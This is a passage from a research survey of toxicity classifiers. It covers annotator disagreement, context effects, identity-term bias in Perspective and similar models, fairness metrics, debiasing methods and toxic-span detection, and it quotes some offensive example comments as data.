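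On average, the pools' toxicity ratings barely differed. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool. If the LGBTQ pool called 10% of comments toxic, the control pool would call about 9.6% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly. The gaps were larger on some of the more specific questions, with an odds ratio of 0.905 between the control and LGBTQ pools for attacks on identity and 0.714 between the control and African American pools for threats.

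The pools disagreed more about individual comments than their averages show. For about 12% of comments, the African American pool's mean rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale, and the same was true of the LGBTQ pool. These differences went in both directions and largely cancelled out in the averages. The table shows four of the hundred comments with the largest gaps. Some are shortened.

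| Comment | Control pool: toxic | Other pool: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 (LGBTQ) |
| "Homosexuality, transgender sex-all are deviations from normal human behavior" | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (LGBTQ) |
| "he's not brown enough for ya to be labeled a terrorist" | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 (African American) |
| "the killer was black and the victims were white" | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (African American) |

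The third comment seems to mock a double standard in how people use the word "terrorist", and the fourth uses a plain statement of fact to insinuate something about race. In both cases the African American annotators seem to have responded to what the comment implied, and the control pool to its literal wording. Such examples are persuasive but rare. Some gaps of a full point would also appear between two pools from the same group, because each average comes from only five people. Goyal and colleagues emphasise that 71% of the comments with large gaps mention identity, compared with about 49% of those with no gap. But they chose two-thirds of all the comments for mentioning one of the two groups, so 71% is only slightly more than expected.

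The effect of being LGBTQ was much smaller in this study than in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, likely in part because Goyal and colleagues trained their annotators. They selected people who scored well on a set of screening questions, with a minimum of 75% correct, and showed them an explanation after each wrong answer. Kumar and colleagues asked for participants' own views. Screening may therefore remove some of the differences in judgment that a diverse pool is meant to capture, even though Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous comments about the two groups out of the test. The studies also used different comments, which came from news sites in Goyal and colleagues' study and partly from 4chan in Kumar and colleagues'.

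Goyal and colleagues also trained a BERT classifier on each pool's ratings. On HateCheck, a set of test cases for hate speech classifiers, the LGBTQ model had a ROC AUC of 0.792, the control model 0.746, the African American model 0.709 and Perspective 0.664. Goyal and colleagues cite results like these as evidence that a small dataset from a specialised pool can beat a large general one. However, the control model also beat Perspective, so the pool's identity can't fully explain the result. On the Civil Comments test set, the African American model scored 0.914, the control model 0.903 and the LGBTQ model 0.869. General crowd workers had labelled that test set, so the LGBTQ model's lower score may partly reflect a difference of opinion with those workers rather than a worse classifier.

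### What the rest of the conversation changes

Most annotators see a comment without the one it replies to. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile until one learns that the previous comment asked for the title of "that 'hell out' movie". The instructions that Goyal and colleagues reproduce let annotators answer "I'm not sure" if a comment might be toxic depending on its context.

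Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, measured how often context changes whether people label a Wikipedia comment as toxic. They gave 250 random talk-page comments to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion title. Three people from each group judged each comment. Seeing the context changed 13 of the 250 labels (5.2%), nine to toxic and four to non-toxic.

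Xenos and colleagues ran a similar test on 10,000 of the Civil Comments. Five new annotators judged each comment after seeing the previous one, and the researchers compared their answers with the original ratings, which were given without context. The share of annotators who called a comment toxic fell for 24.3% of comments, rose for 9.6% and stayed the same for the rest. The yes-or-no label changed for only 5.3%. The changes in vote share are partly an effect of the group sizes. If one of the original ten annotators had called a comment toxic, the share was 0.1, which a group of five can't produce.

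About one label in twenty changed in each experiment. Most comments are plainly harmless with or without context, so the changes are much larger relative to the number of toxic comments. On Wikipedia, the group without context called 11 comments toxic, and the group that saw the conversation called four of those harmless. The group with context called 16 comments toxic, including nine that the other group had called harmless. Some of these labels might have changed anyway, since three different people can easily reach a different majority. Even so, a dataset that is accurate for 95% of comments could be wrong about a large fraction of the toxic ones.

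The two experiments found opposite effects. Context made Wikipedia comments look more toxic, as it did in a larger comparison by Pavlopoulos and colleagues, where annotators called 0.6% of 10,000 comments toxic without context and 1.5% of another 10,000 with it. In the Civil Comments, context more often made comments look less toxic. Xenos and colleagues describe this result as consistent with the earlier work, but the earlier paper reports the opposite. How the researchers presented context to the Wikipedia annotators may partly explain the difference. The annotators tended to ignore longer stretches of conversation, so the researchers showed them only one earlier comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the reply. That question may have made them look harder for toxicity. The sites, annotators and years also differed, so neither result gives a general rule.

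Giving classifiers the previous comment as well has helped little. Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried several designs and found no improvement. Xenos and colleagues joined the previous comment to the one they wanted Perspective to score. This reduced its error on comments where the vote share had changed by at least 0.2, but such comments are so rare that the gain disappeared in the average over all comments. The labels may be limiting the classifiers, which can learn little from context if few training comments depend on it.

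Xenos and colleagues suggest collecting more comments whose perceived toxicity depends on context. They trained a model to predict how much context would change the share of annotators who call a comment toxic. It did this fairly well from the comment alone, with a ROC AUC of 0.80. Moderators could use a similar model to decide when to read the earlier comments in a thread.

### What happens to a 6–4 vote

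Majority labels can also make a classifier look more accurate than it is for individual readers. Suppose six of ten people call a comment toxic, so the majority label is "toxic". A classifier that flags the comment is scored as correct, although it disagrees with four of the ten people. No yes-or-no classifier could agree with more than six of them.

The table extends the example to five invented comments and a classifier that matches every majority label.

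| Votes for "toxic" | Majority label | Classifier's answer | People it agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | not toxic | not toxic | 10 |
| 1 of 10 | not toxic | not toxic | 9 |
| 4 of 10 | not toxic | not toxic | 6 |
| 6 of 10 | toxic | toxic | 6 |
| 9 of 10 | toxic | toxic | 9 |

The classifier's accuracy is 100% against the majority labels but 80% against the individual votes (40 of 50). On the two comments it flags, it agrees with 15 of 20 votes (75%). On a real site, the gap between accuracy against majority labels and accuracy against individual votes would be small across all comments, because most are harmless and nearly everyone agrees about them. It would be much larger among the flagged comments, which are the ones that matter to a moderator.

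Counting every vote can understate a classifier's accuracy, because some votes are slips. An annotator who was tired or misread the comment might answer differently the next day. Gordon and colleagues (2021) proposed a correction called the disagreement deconvolution. It estimates how consistent annotators are with themselves, removes the disagreement that inconsistency can explain, and compares the classifier with the stable opinions that remain. If one of the four "not toxic" votes in the 6–4 case was a slip, the stable split is 7–3, and the classifier agrees with seven people out of ten instead of six. The corrected accuracy therefore lies between the higher figure from majority labels and the lower one from raw votes. Kumar and colleagues cite this work as a possible reason why classifiers do well on benchmarks but less well in practice.

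In *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans*, Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 60 comments from the 2018 Kaggle data that had split their annotators three to two in favour of "toxic". They judged that only 11 had a clear answer, seven toxic and four not toxic. In 46 they found something that readers could reasonably interpret differently, most often whether a remark was an insult at all. Twelve of the 60 attacked a thing instead of a person, such as one telling another editor that "your edits are trolling, are uncivil, and are ridiculous". On this evidence, most close votes reflect real differences of opinion rather than noise. However, the annotators were all data science students, mostly from Eastern Europe, and the researchers' reading of the comments is also a matter of judgement.

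Readers may not consider a comment toxic even when Perspective gives it a high score. In Kumar and colleagues' survey, the median participant considered only 51% of the comments that Perspective scored at 0.9 or above to be at least moderately toxic. The figure would be higher if "slightly toxic" counted. The sample also favoured disputed comments and left out most ordinary ones, so it does not measure Perspective's precision on a typical site.

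### Alternatives to the majority label

One response to disagreement among annotators is to publish the individual votes, as Jigsaw did for the Civil Comments, and train classifiers on vote shares. But a vote share doesn't show who disagreed. A share of 0.5 could mean everyone was unsure, or that one group was certain the comment was toxic and another was certain it was not. The share also depends on which annotators were in the pool. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, Jigsaw thought giving some annotators more weight, based on their expertise or background, might improve accuracy, but left this to future work. Someone would have to choose the weights, and a site would still need a threshold for treating a comment as toxic.

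Researchers can also change how votes become a label. Pachinger and colleagues labelled comments with a 3–2 vote for "toxic" as toxic and dropped those with a 3–2 vote against. They did this to avoid missing comments that a minority found toxic. But it also removes some of the hardest comments from the test set, so a classifier scores better on the remaining comments than it would on a real site.

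A more ambitious response is to predict each annotator's answer. A multi-annotator model has a shared network that processes the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator. In jury learning, a later proposal by Gordon and colleagues, the people running a site choose the make-up of a jury, for example how many members should belong to the group that a comment discusses. The model then predicts each juror's answer and combines the answers into a decision. Jury learning makes the choice of whose opinion counts visible, but someone still has to make that choice. It also requires personal information about annotators and enough labels from each one. Kumar and colleagues' participants rated only 20 comments each, which gives a model little to learn from about each person.

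Predicting a group's reactions needs less data than predicting each person's, but it loses much of the benefit. Kumar and colleagues adjusted Perspective's threshold to try to better predict which comments people wanted to avoid. With one threshold for everyone, the accuracy was 0.37. Separate thresholds for demographic groups raised it by at most 21% in relative terms, with age groups gaining the most. A separate threshold for each person raised the average accuracy to 0.68, which the paper reports as an 86% improvement.

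The 86% overstates what personal thresholds can do. The shared threshold gave the best balance of precision and recall, but its precision of 0.35 and accuracy of 0.37 imply that it flagged almost every comment. Flagging nothing would have been right about two-thirds of the time, nearly as often as the personal thresholds were. The paper also doesn't mention testing the thresholds on comments other than those used to choose them. A personal threshold can make a filter stricter or more lenient, but it can't change the order of the scores, so it wouldn't help someone who minds prejudice but not swearing if the classifier scores the swearing higher.

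The opposite response is to leave annotators less room for their own opinions. Röttger and colleagues call this the prescriptive approach, in contrast to the descriptive approach, which collects personal judgements. Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in their experiment, but such guidelines transfer the decision from the annotators to whoever wrote the rules, so the labels no longer show how many people a comment would upset. The labels may also be unfair. Sap and colleagues point out that researchers have found bias against African American English in some datasets whose annotators had detailed definitions. The prescriptive approach suits a platform that wants to enforce its own rules consistently, but not a researcher who wants to know how people react to a comment.

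## Why did classifiers treat identity words as toxic?

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave a high toxicity score to "I am a gay man", a plain statement about the writer that few annotators would call toxic. Vasserman's slides about Jigsaw's work, *Conversation—AI*, give more examples from a classifier of this kind. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, "Being transgender is independent of sexual orientation" 0.52, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" 0.46.

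Users noticed the false positives that Jigsaw's own checks had missed. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, a page from a machine learning course, Perspective had done well on its test data, and the team had also audited the annotators' labels for accuracy.

Dixon and colleagues call this unintended bias, which they define as a classifier performing better on comments with some identity terms than on comments with others. They distinguish it from unfairness, which depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to talk about being gay. If moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments that contain "gay" may be published sooner than other comments.

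### A word that appeared mostly in insults

Dixon and colleagues traced the bias to the training data. They listed about 50 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in all comments.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
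| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |

About 9.6% of all the comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 3% × 9.6% / 0.5% ≈ 58%.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020) found in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" in this collection were toxic. A program that called every such comment toxic would therefore be right more often than not. The classifier learns a large positive weight for the word because this reduces the training loss. Most terms were much less skewed. For example, 34.4% of comments with "homosexual" and 13.1% of those with "black" were toxic.

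The labels may well have been correct, since people on Wikipedia often did use "gay" as an insult, but the data had too few ordinary uses of the word. Dixon and colleagues used a convolutional network, which can take neighbouring words into account, but with so few harmless examples, doing so could barely improve its accuracy on that data. An ordinary test set doesn't reveal the problem because its comments come from the same source and have the same skew, and only one in 200 contains the word.

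Comment length made the problem worse, because toxic comments tend to be short and the skew for identity terms was strongest among short comments. In a sentence such as "I am a gay man", both the short length and the word "gay" were therefore associated with toxicity in the training data.

### Adding harmless passages

Dixon and colleagues addressed this by adding harmless uses of the terms. They took passages from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed were not toxic, and confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. Harmless comments containing the terms were rare, so using articles saved them from having to search for more. For each term that appeared too often in toxic comments, they added enough passages in each range of comment lengths to bring the toxic share down to the average for the whole collection.

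The researchers added 4,620 passages to 127,820 training comments, an increase of 3.6%. Most of the passages were probably for the word "gay". If 57.4% of the training comments with that word were toxic, lowering the share to 9.6% would take about 3,500 new passages. The researchers also trained a control classifier with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia articles instead, to check that any improvement didn't just come from having more data.

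To measure the bias, researchers wrote sentence templates and filled them with each identity term. For example, "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appears in the same sentences, so any difference in scores between terms comes from the classifier.

The researchers summarised the differences in a number called the false-positive equality difference:

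Σ<sub>t</sub> |FPR − FPR<sub>t</sub>|

FPR is the false-positive rate on all the template sentences, and FPR<sub>t</sub> is the rate on those containing term t. If the overall rate is 10% and the rate for "gay" is 60%, "gay" adds 0.5 to the sum. A second sum compares false-negative rates, the shares of toxic sentences that the classifier missed. For each classifier, the researchers set the threshold where its false-positive and false-negative rates were equal on ordinary comments.

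| Measure | Original | Chosen passages added | Random passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROC AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| ROC AUC, templates | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| Equality difference, false positives | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| Equality difference, false negatives | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |

The chosen passages reduced the bias with almost no effect on ordinary comments, while the random ones didn't help. However, the published sums look too large, since each term can add at most 1 and 50 terms can't total 74. Dixon and colleagues trained each classifier ten times, and Zhang and colleagues reprint the first figure as 7.413, so the published values are probably totals over ten runs. If so, the average term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and 11 points after it. The repair removed less than a third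 of the bias.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a classifier giving every sentence the same answer has an equality difference of zero, even though it is useless. Researchers therefore need to report accuracy alongside the equality difference.

### Finding a measure that works on real comments

The equality difference depends on a threshold, but many sites use the scores to rank comments. ROC AUC needs no threshold, but calculating it separately for each group can hide the bias. Suppose harmless comments with "gay" score 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while harmless comments without the word score 0.1 and toxic ones 0.5. Each group then has a perfect ROC AUC, but any threshold low enough to catch the toxic comments at 0.5 also flags every harmless comment with "gay".

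Dixon and colleagues proposed detecting this with pinned AUC, the ROC AUC on a mixture in which half the comments contain the term and half are a random sample of all comments. In *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) advised against using it on real data. When they removed half of the harmless "gay" sentences from the template test, the pinned AUC for "gay" rose from 0.87 to 0.91 for the first version of Perspective, suggesting less bias even though the classifier had not changed.

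This happens because pinned AUC averages four comparisons, each weighted by its number of pairs. The bias shows up mainly in the comparison between harmless comments with the term and toxic comments from the random sample. That comparison accounts for 25% of the pairs when both halves of the mixture are evenly split between toxic and harmless, but only about 17% after the removal. In real data the toxic share varies from group to group, so differences in pinned AUC may have nothing to do with the classifier.

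Borkan and colleagues introduced the replacement in the paper that released the labelled Civil Comments, and it keeps the comparisons separate. The subgroup is the comments that mention a particular identity, the background is all other comments, and "positive" means toxic.

| Metric | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | subgroup | subgroup | The classifier confuses toxic and harmless comments about the group |
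| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | background | subgroup | Harmless comments about the group score too high |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | subgroup | background | Toxic comments about the group score too low |

For example, suppose three toxic background comments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and two harmless subgroup comments score 0.8 and 0.3. The toxic comment scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, but 0.7 and 0.6 both fall below 0.8, so the BPSN AUC is 4/6, or 0.67. If the subgroup's toxic comments score 0.95 and 0.85, its subgroup AUC is 1. The classifier ranks comments about the group correctly among themselves, but it scores them all too high compared with the rest.

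### Two versions of Perspective

Borkan and colleagues used the new metrics to compare Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, which Jigsaw had trained with added harmless text. The table gives BPSN AUCs on the template sentences.

| Term | Version 1 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The 0.43 is worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing, which means that version 1 usually scored a harmless sentence with "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence without it. The subgroup and BNSP AUCs were close to 1 for both versions, so the problem was almost entirely false positives.

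Even version 6 didn't treat the terms alike. Borkan and colleagues also measured how often a harmless sentence with a term outscores a harmless sentence without it, which should happen half the time. Their figures imply that it happened about 95% of the time for "homosexual" in version 6. The rate for "black" rose from 76% to 82%, although the BPSN AUC was almost perfect. A difference like this doesn't matter to a site with a well-placed threshold, because the harmless sentences still score below the toxic ones. But it could distort a study that compares average toxicity between topics.

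The improvement was much smaller on real comments from the Civil Comments dataset. Scores improved for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most harmless text, but changed little across comments of all lengths. Scores for groups for which Jigsaw had added no text, such as black and Asian people, did not improve even on short comments. Both versions did worse on real comments than on the templates. Real comments mention groups in many more ways than a list of terms can cover, and their labels are less certain, so some of the apparent errors may be disagreements with annotators.

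### The 2019 Kaggle challenge

Jigsaw used the three metrics in a 2019 Kaggle contest, in which more than 3,000 teams trained classifiers on the Civil Comments. The contest scored entries on nine identities: male, female, homosexual, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and psychiatric or mental illness. According to Unitary, only identities with more than 500 examples in the test set counted. This left out transgender people, even though "transgender" was one of the words that had exposed the problem.

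The scoring code in mlebench, a benchmark made from past Kaggle contests, shows how the metrics were combined. For each of the three, the code takes a power mean over the nine identities. If m<sub>s</sub> is the value for identity s, then

M = (<sup>1</sup>/<sub>9</sub> × Σ<sub>s</sub> m<sub>s</sub><sup>−5</sup>)<sup>−1/5</sup>

and the final score is

0.25 × overall ROC AUC + 0.25 × (M<sub>subgroup</sub> + M<sub>BPSN</sub> + M<sub>BNSP</sub>).

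The exponent of −5 gives the lowest values the most influence. If eight identities have a value of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.75, the ordinary average is 0.928 but the power mean is 0.908. A team therefore gained more by raising its lowest value than by raising a higher one by the same amount.

An ensemble achieved the top score, 0.94734. According to Vasserman, the winners used BERT and weighted training comments according to the identities they mentioned. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* reports a close 0.94295 for a single BERT model, and Unitary reports 0.93639 for the "unbiased" version of Detoxify.

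A higher score in this contest doesn't necessarily mean less bias, because every part of the formula also rises when a classifier simply gets better at detecting toxicity. Vaidya, Mai and Ning (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*, trained several standard designs on the contest's data. They made no attempt to reduce bias in logistic regression or the best recurrent network, yet the power mean of the subgroup AUCs was 0.8999 for the first and 0.9325 for the second. Checking whether a classifier treats groups alike requires looking at each group's values separately.

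### Changing the weights of training comments

Giving comments different weights has the same aim as adding harmless passages, but needs no new text. Zhang and colleagues multiply each comment's loss by

w = P(y) / P(y | z),

where y is the comment's label and z is the identity terms it contains. For a toxic comment with "gay", the weight is 0.096/0.574, or 0.17. For a harmless one it is 0.904/0.426, or 2.12. Each harmless comment with "gay" then counts nearly 13 times as much as a toxic one, and the weighted toxic share for the word falls to 9.6%, the same as for all comments. In practice, Zhang and colleagues also included comment length in z, as Dixon and colleagues had done when choosing passages.

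On the Wikipedia data, weighting reduced the false-positive equality difference from 7.41 to 4.80, below the 5.29 that Dixon and colleagues achieved with added passages. On the Civil Comments data, it fell from 3.09 to 0.09. ROC AUC on ordinary comments dropped slightly, from 0.960 to 0.956 on Wikipedia and from 0.928 to 0.922 on Civil Comments.

Some loss of accuracy is expected. The method assumes that, without social prejudice, comments about every group would be equally likely to be toxic. On a real site, comments that mention gay people are abusive more often than average, so the word "gay" is a useful clue. A classifier that doesn't use it is slightly less accurate, but it also flags fewer people for mentioning who they are.

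Rebalancing can also increase false positives. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) trained classifiers on equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, with and without identity mentions. Half of this training set was toxic, compared with 8% of the original data, so the classifiers flagged far more comments of every kind. In logistic regression, the false-positive rate rose from 3% to 10% for comments that mention an identity and from 1% to 6% for the rest. The ratio between the two rates narrowed, but harmless comments that mention an identity were flagged more often than before. Dixon and colleagues had avoided this by matching the toxic share of comments containing each term to the overall toxic share instead of to 50%.

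Vaidya and colleagues tried multi-task training, in which one network predicts both whether a comment is toxic and which identities it mentions. This is meant to teach the network to separate a comment's subject from its hostility. The power mean of the subgroup AUCs rose from 0.9325 for the best standard network to 0.9407, and the BPSN AUCs for homosexual, black, Muslim and Jewish identities rose by about 5–7% on average. But Vaidya and colleagues also tripled the weight of harmless comments that mention an identity, so part of the gain may come from the weighting.

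### Swapping one identity for another

A different approach starts from single comments instead of group averages. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, ask how much a score changes when one identity term replaces another. Their baseline classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" 0.02. They call the average size of such changes the counterfactual token fairness gap, and they tried three ways to reduce it:

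- Blindness replaces every identity term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can't tell which group a comment mentions.
- Augmentation adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped and the labels unchanged.
- Logit pairing adds a penalty to the training loss, λ × |z − z′|, where z and z′ are the sums that go into the sigmoid for a comment and its swapped copy. A larger λ makes the penalty stricter.

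Garg and colleagues used 35 terms in training and held back others to test whether the repairs also worked on terms the classifier hadn't been trained on. The gaps in the table are for short, harmless comments from another forum.

| Repair | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-back terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
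| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness closes the gap by definition, but the classifier then labels both sentences toxic at a threshold of 0.5. The placeholder takes on an average of the associations of all the terms it replaces. Logit pairing gives both sentences a low score, which is what a site would want. But none of the repairs helped much with terms outside the training list, so developers would have to keep updating the list as vocabulary changes. Every classifier had a ROC AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 on the ordinary test set, another sign that ROC AUC is a poor measure of how classifiers treat identity terms.

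Comments that differ only in the identity term should not always get equal scores. Garg and colleagues give the example of "That's so gay", which many people use as an insult, unlike "That's so straight". Logit pairing pushes the two scores together, and the classifier that used it missed more toxic comments. Of the test comments with identity terms, it misclassified 83 that the baseline had classified correctly. The researchers judged that 27 of these depended on the particular group mentioned. They tried applying logit pairing only to harmless comments, but the classifier still treated the terms as interchangeable in toxic ones.

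Swapping single words also fails when other words in the sentence indicate the group. Changing "Christians go to church" into a sentence about Jews means replacing "church" as well. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to swap several words at once. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (2022) avoids word lists by training a transformer not to concentrate its attention on a few words.

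### Limits of automated debiasing

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested general-purpose repairs that had worked on other language tasks. They fine-tuned a large version of RoBERTa on the tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. Without repairs, the model flagged 10.2% of the harmless tweets that contained a neutral identity term such as "gay", "female" or "Muslim".

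One way to reduce this bias is to train two models together. The first is given only the suspect words, which encourages the second to rely on other evidence, and the first is then discarded. Zhou and colleagues could not use this method for identity terms alone, because those terms predicted the labels too poorly for the first model to be useful. When they used it for swear words, the false-positive rate for tweets with neutral identity terms rose to 14.0%, and overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. The second model may have relied more on identity terms because its training discouraged it from using swear words.

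The other kind of repair removes training examples that are suspiciously easy to classify. Keeping only the hardest third of the tweets cut the correlation between neutral identity terms and the toxic label from 0.04 to 0.01. A classifier trained on that third produced fewer false positives on tweets with these terms and was about as accurate as before. But keeping only the easiest third also reduced the false positives, although it raised the correlation to 0.08. A weaker correlation in the training data therefore does not guarantee a less biased classifier, so researchers have to test the classifier itself.

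Zhou and colleagues conclude that correcting the labels works better than trying to debias a classifier trained on flawed ones. They tested this on dialect, so it may not carry over to identity terms. For "gay" in the Wikipedia comments, the main problem was a shortage of harmless examples, which correcting labels would not supply. These experiments used classifiers built between 2017 and 2022, so they do not show how much of the bias remains in current classifiers and LLMs.

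## What else do classifiers use as signs of toxicity?

Identity terms are one of several cues that can mislead a classifier. To find others, van Aken and colleagues examined the errors made by the ensemble they had trained on the Kaggle data. On the "toxic" label, it missed 1,794 toxic comments and flagged 1,581 that annotators had labelled harmless. The researchers sorted a random sample of 200 comments from each group into classes, which could overlap.

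| Error | Class | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | No common swear or hate word | "she looks like a horse" | 50% |
| Missed | Rare, misspelt or slang words | "fucc nicca yu pose to be pullin up" | 30% |
| Missed | Doubtful label | A plea never to call another editor "an idiot" | 23% |
| Missed | Rhetorical question | "have you no brain?!?!" | 21% |
| Missed | Metaphor or comparison | "Who are you a sockpuppet for?" | 16% |
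| Missed | Sarcasm | "hope you're proud of yourself. Another milestone in idiocy." | 11% |
| False alarm | Swear word | "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud." | 60% |
| False alarm | Doubtful label | "IF YOU LOOK THIS UP UR A DUMB RUSSIAN" | 53% |
| False alarm | Quotation or reference | "I deleted the Jews are dumb comment." | 17% |
| False alarm | Rare words | "WTF man. Dan Whyte is Scottish" | 8% |

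One would expect this pattern if the ensemble relied heavily on swear words, but van Aken and colleagues do not report how many comments with swear words it classified correctly.

Many of the ensemble's apparent errors may be labelling mistakes. In their samples, the researchers judged that 53% of the false alarms were toxic and 23% of the missed comments were not. If the samples are typical, the researchers would judge the ensemble correct on about 1,250 of its 3,375 errors, or 37%. But they reread only comments on which the ensemble and the annotators disagreed, so they could not find any labelling mistakes that the ensemble reproduced.

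### Words that accompany insults

The weights of a logistic regression can directly show which words it uses as signs of toxicity. Rastogi and colleagues examined the most important words in their classifiers and found "wasted" among these signs. The word may have gained its weight because of its slang meaning or, like "you", because it appeared near insults. Someone would have to read the comments to find out, since the weight alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

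Neural networks have no single weight for each word, and outsiders cannot inspect a commercial service at all. Researchers can still edit a comment and see how much the score changes. The simplest test is to delete a word, as Unitary did with "stupid" in the sentence about an essay. But if a comment contains two insults, deleting either one may barely change the score, which would wrongly suggest that neither affects it.

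Shapley values reduce this problem by averaging over different combinations of hidden words. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, used them to audit five commercial moderation services. Suppose a classifier gives the comment "damn good" these scores when some of its words are hidden:

| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.05 |
| good | 0.03 |
| damn | 0.65 |
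| damn good | 0.45 |

Revealing "damn" first raises the score by 0.60, and revealing it after "good" raises it by 0.42. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.51. The value for "good" is −0.11, which means it lowers the toxicity score. The two values add up to 0.40, the difference between the score of the full comment and the score with both words hidden. Longer comments have many more combinations of hidden and revealed words, and this part of the audit took over a million queries.

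When Perspective wrongly flagged harmless statements from ToxiGen, a dataset generated by GPT-3, the words that contributed most to the errors included "terrorist", "queer", "black" and "are". "Are" is probably on the list because sweeping claims about groups often contain it. But Perspective wrongly flagged only 1.2% of the harmless statements (about 47 of 3,900), so one or two unusual statements could have put a word on the list.

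### Swear words and toxic spans

For SemEval-2021, a series of research contests in language processing, three annotators also marked the toxic words in each of 10,000 toxic comments from Civil Comments. *ToxCCIn* (Xiang, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2021) lists the words the annotators marked most often, led by "stupid" (1,085 marks), "idiot" (572), "idiots" (378) and "ignorant" (270). The annotators marked swear words less often, with 102 marks for "ass", 100 for "damn" and 62 for "shit".

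The annotators marked nothing in 528 comments, about 5%, because they considered each of these comments toxic as a whole. By contrast, half of the comments that van Aken and colleagues' ensemble missed had no common swear or hate word. The figures come from different sites and measure slightly different things, but they suggest that most labelled toxicity is explicit and that the rest is much harder to detect.

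The marked words also occur in harmless comments, such as "Don't take the bait of the troll." Xiang and colleagues put together 30,000 comments, half of them toxic, to test whether classifiers could tell the difference. About half of the harmless comments contained a word that annotators had often marked as toxic, although no more than 30% of people had called the comment itself toxic. The researchers then trained a version of BERT on both spans and comment labels. It scores every word, and the comment gets the highest of these scores:

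score = max(s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>, …, s<sub>n</sub>).

If three words score 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2, the comment scores 0.9, and a moderator can see which word was responsible.

| Classifier | Toxic comments found | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82% | 17% |
| BERT, comment labels only | 96% | 33% |
| BERT, comment labels and spans | 90% | 12% |

Training on spans cut BERT's false alarms by almost two-thirds. Part of this is a trade-off, since BERT also found fewer of the toxic comments, but its average F1 rose from 0.81 to 0.89. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the design is limited because a sarcastic remark may be toxic without containing a toxic word. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) reports that word lists often mark a toxic string inside a harmless word, such as "lame" in "blame".

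Swear words and insults are nevertheless good evidence of toxicity. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity includes rudeness, and annotators often call a comment toxic because of its language. When Zhou and colleagues trained their classifier to rely less on swear words, it became less accurate. Relying on these words therefore helps a classifier predict how annotators will respond, but it causes mistakes when the rest of the comment changes what the words mean. Hartmann and colleagues note in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that Detoxify's documentation warns that it tends to score profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". These mistakes also affect people who use such words in ordinary conversation more than others.

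### Negation, quotation and counterspeech

An ordinary test set gives a classifier one overall result, which can hide a complete failure on some kinds of comment. Röttger and colleagues built HateCheck, published in 2021, to find such failures. It tests 29 functionalities, meaning specific things a hate speech classifier should be able to do. The researchers chose them from earlier studies and interviews with civil society groups, wrote test cases for each and had annotators check the labels. Many cases are harmless sentences that closely resemble hateful ones, as in these invented examples.

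| What the case tests | Example | Correct answer |
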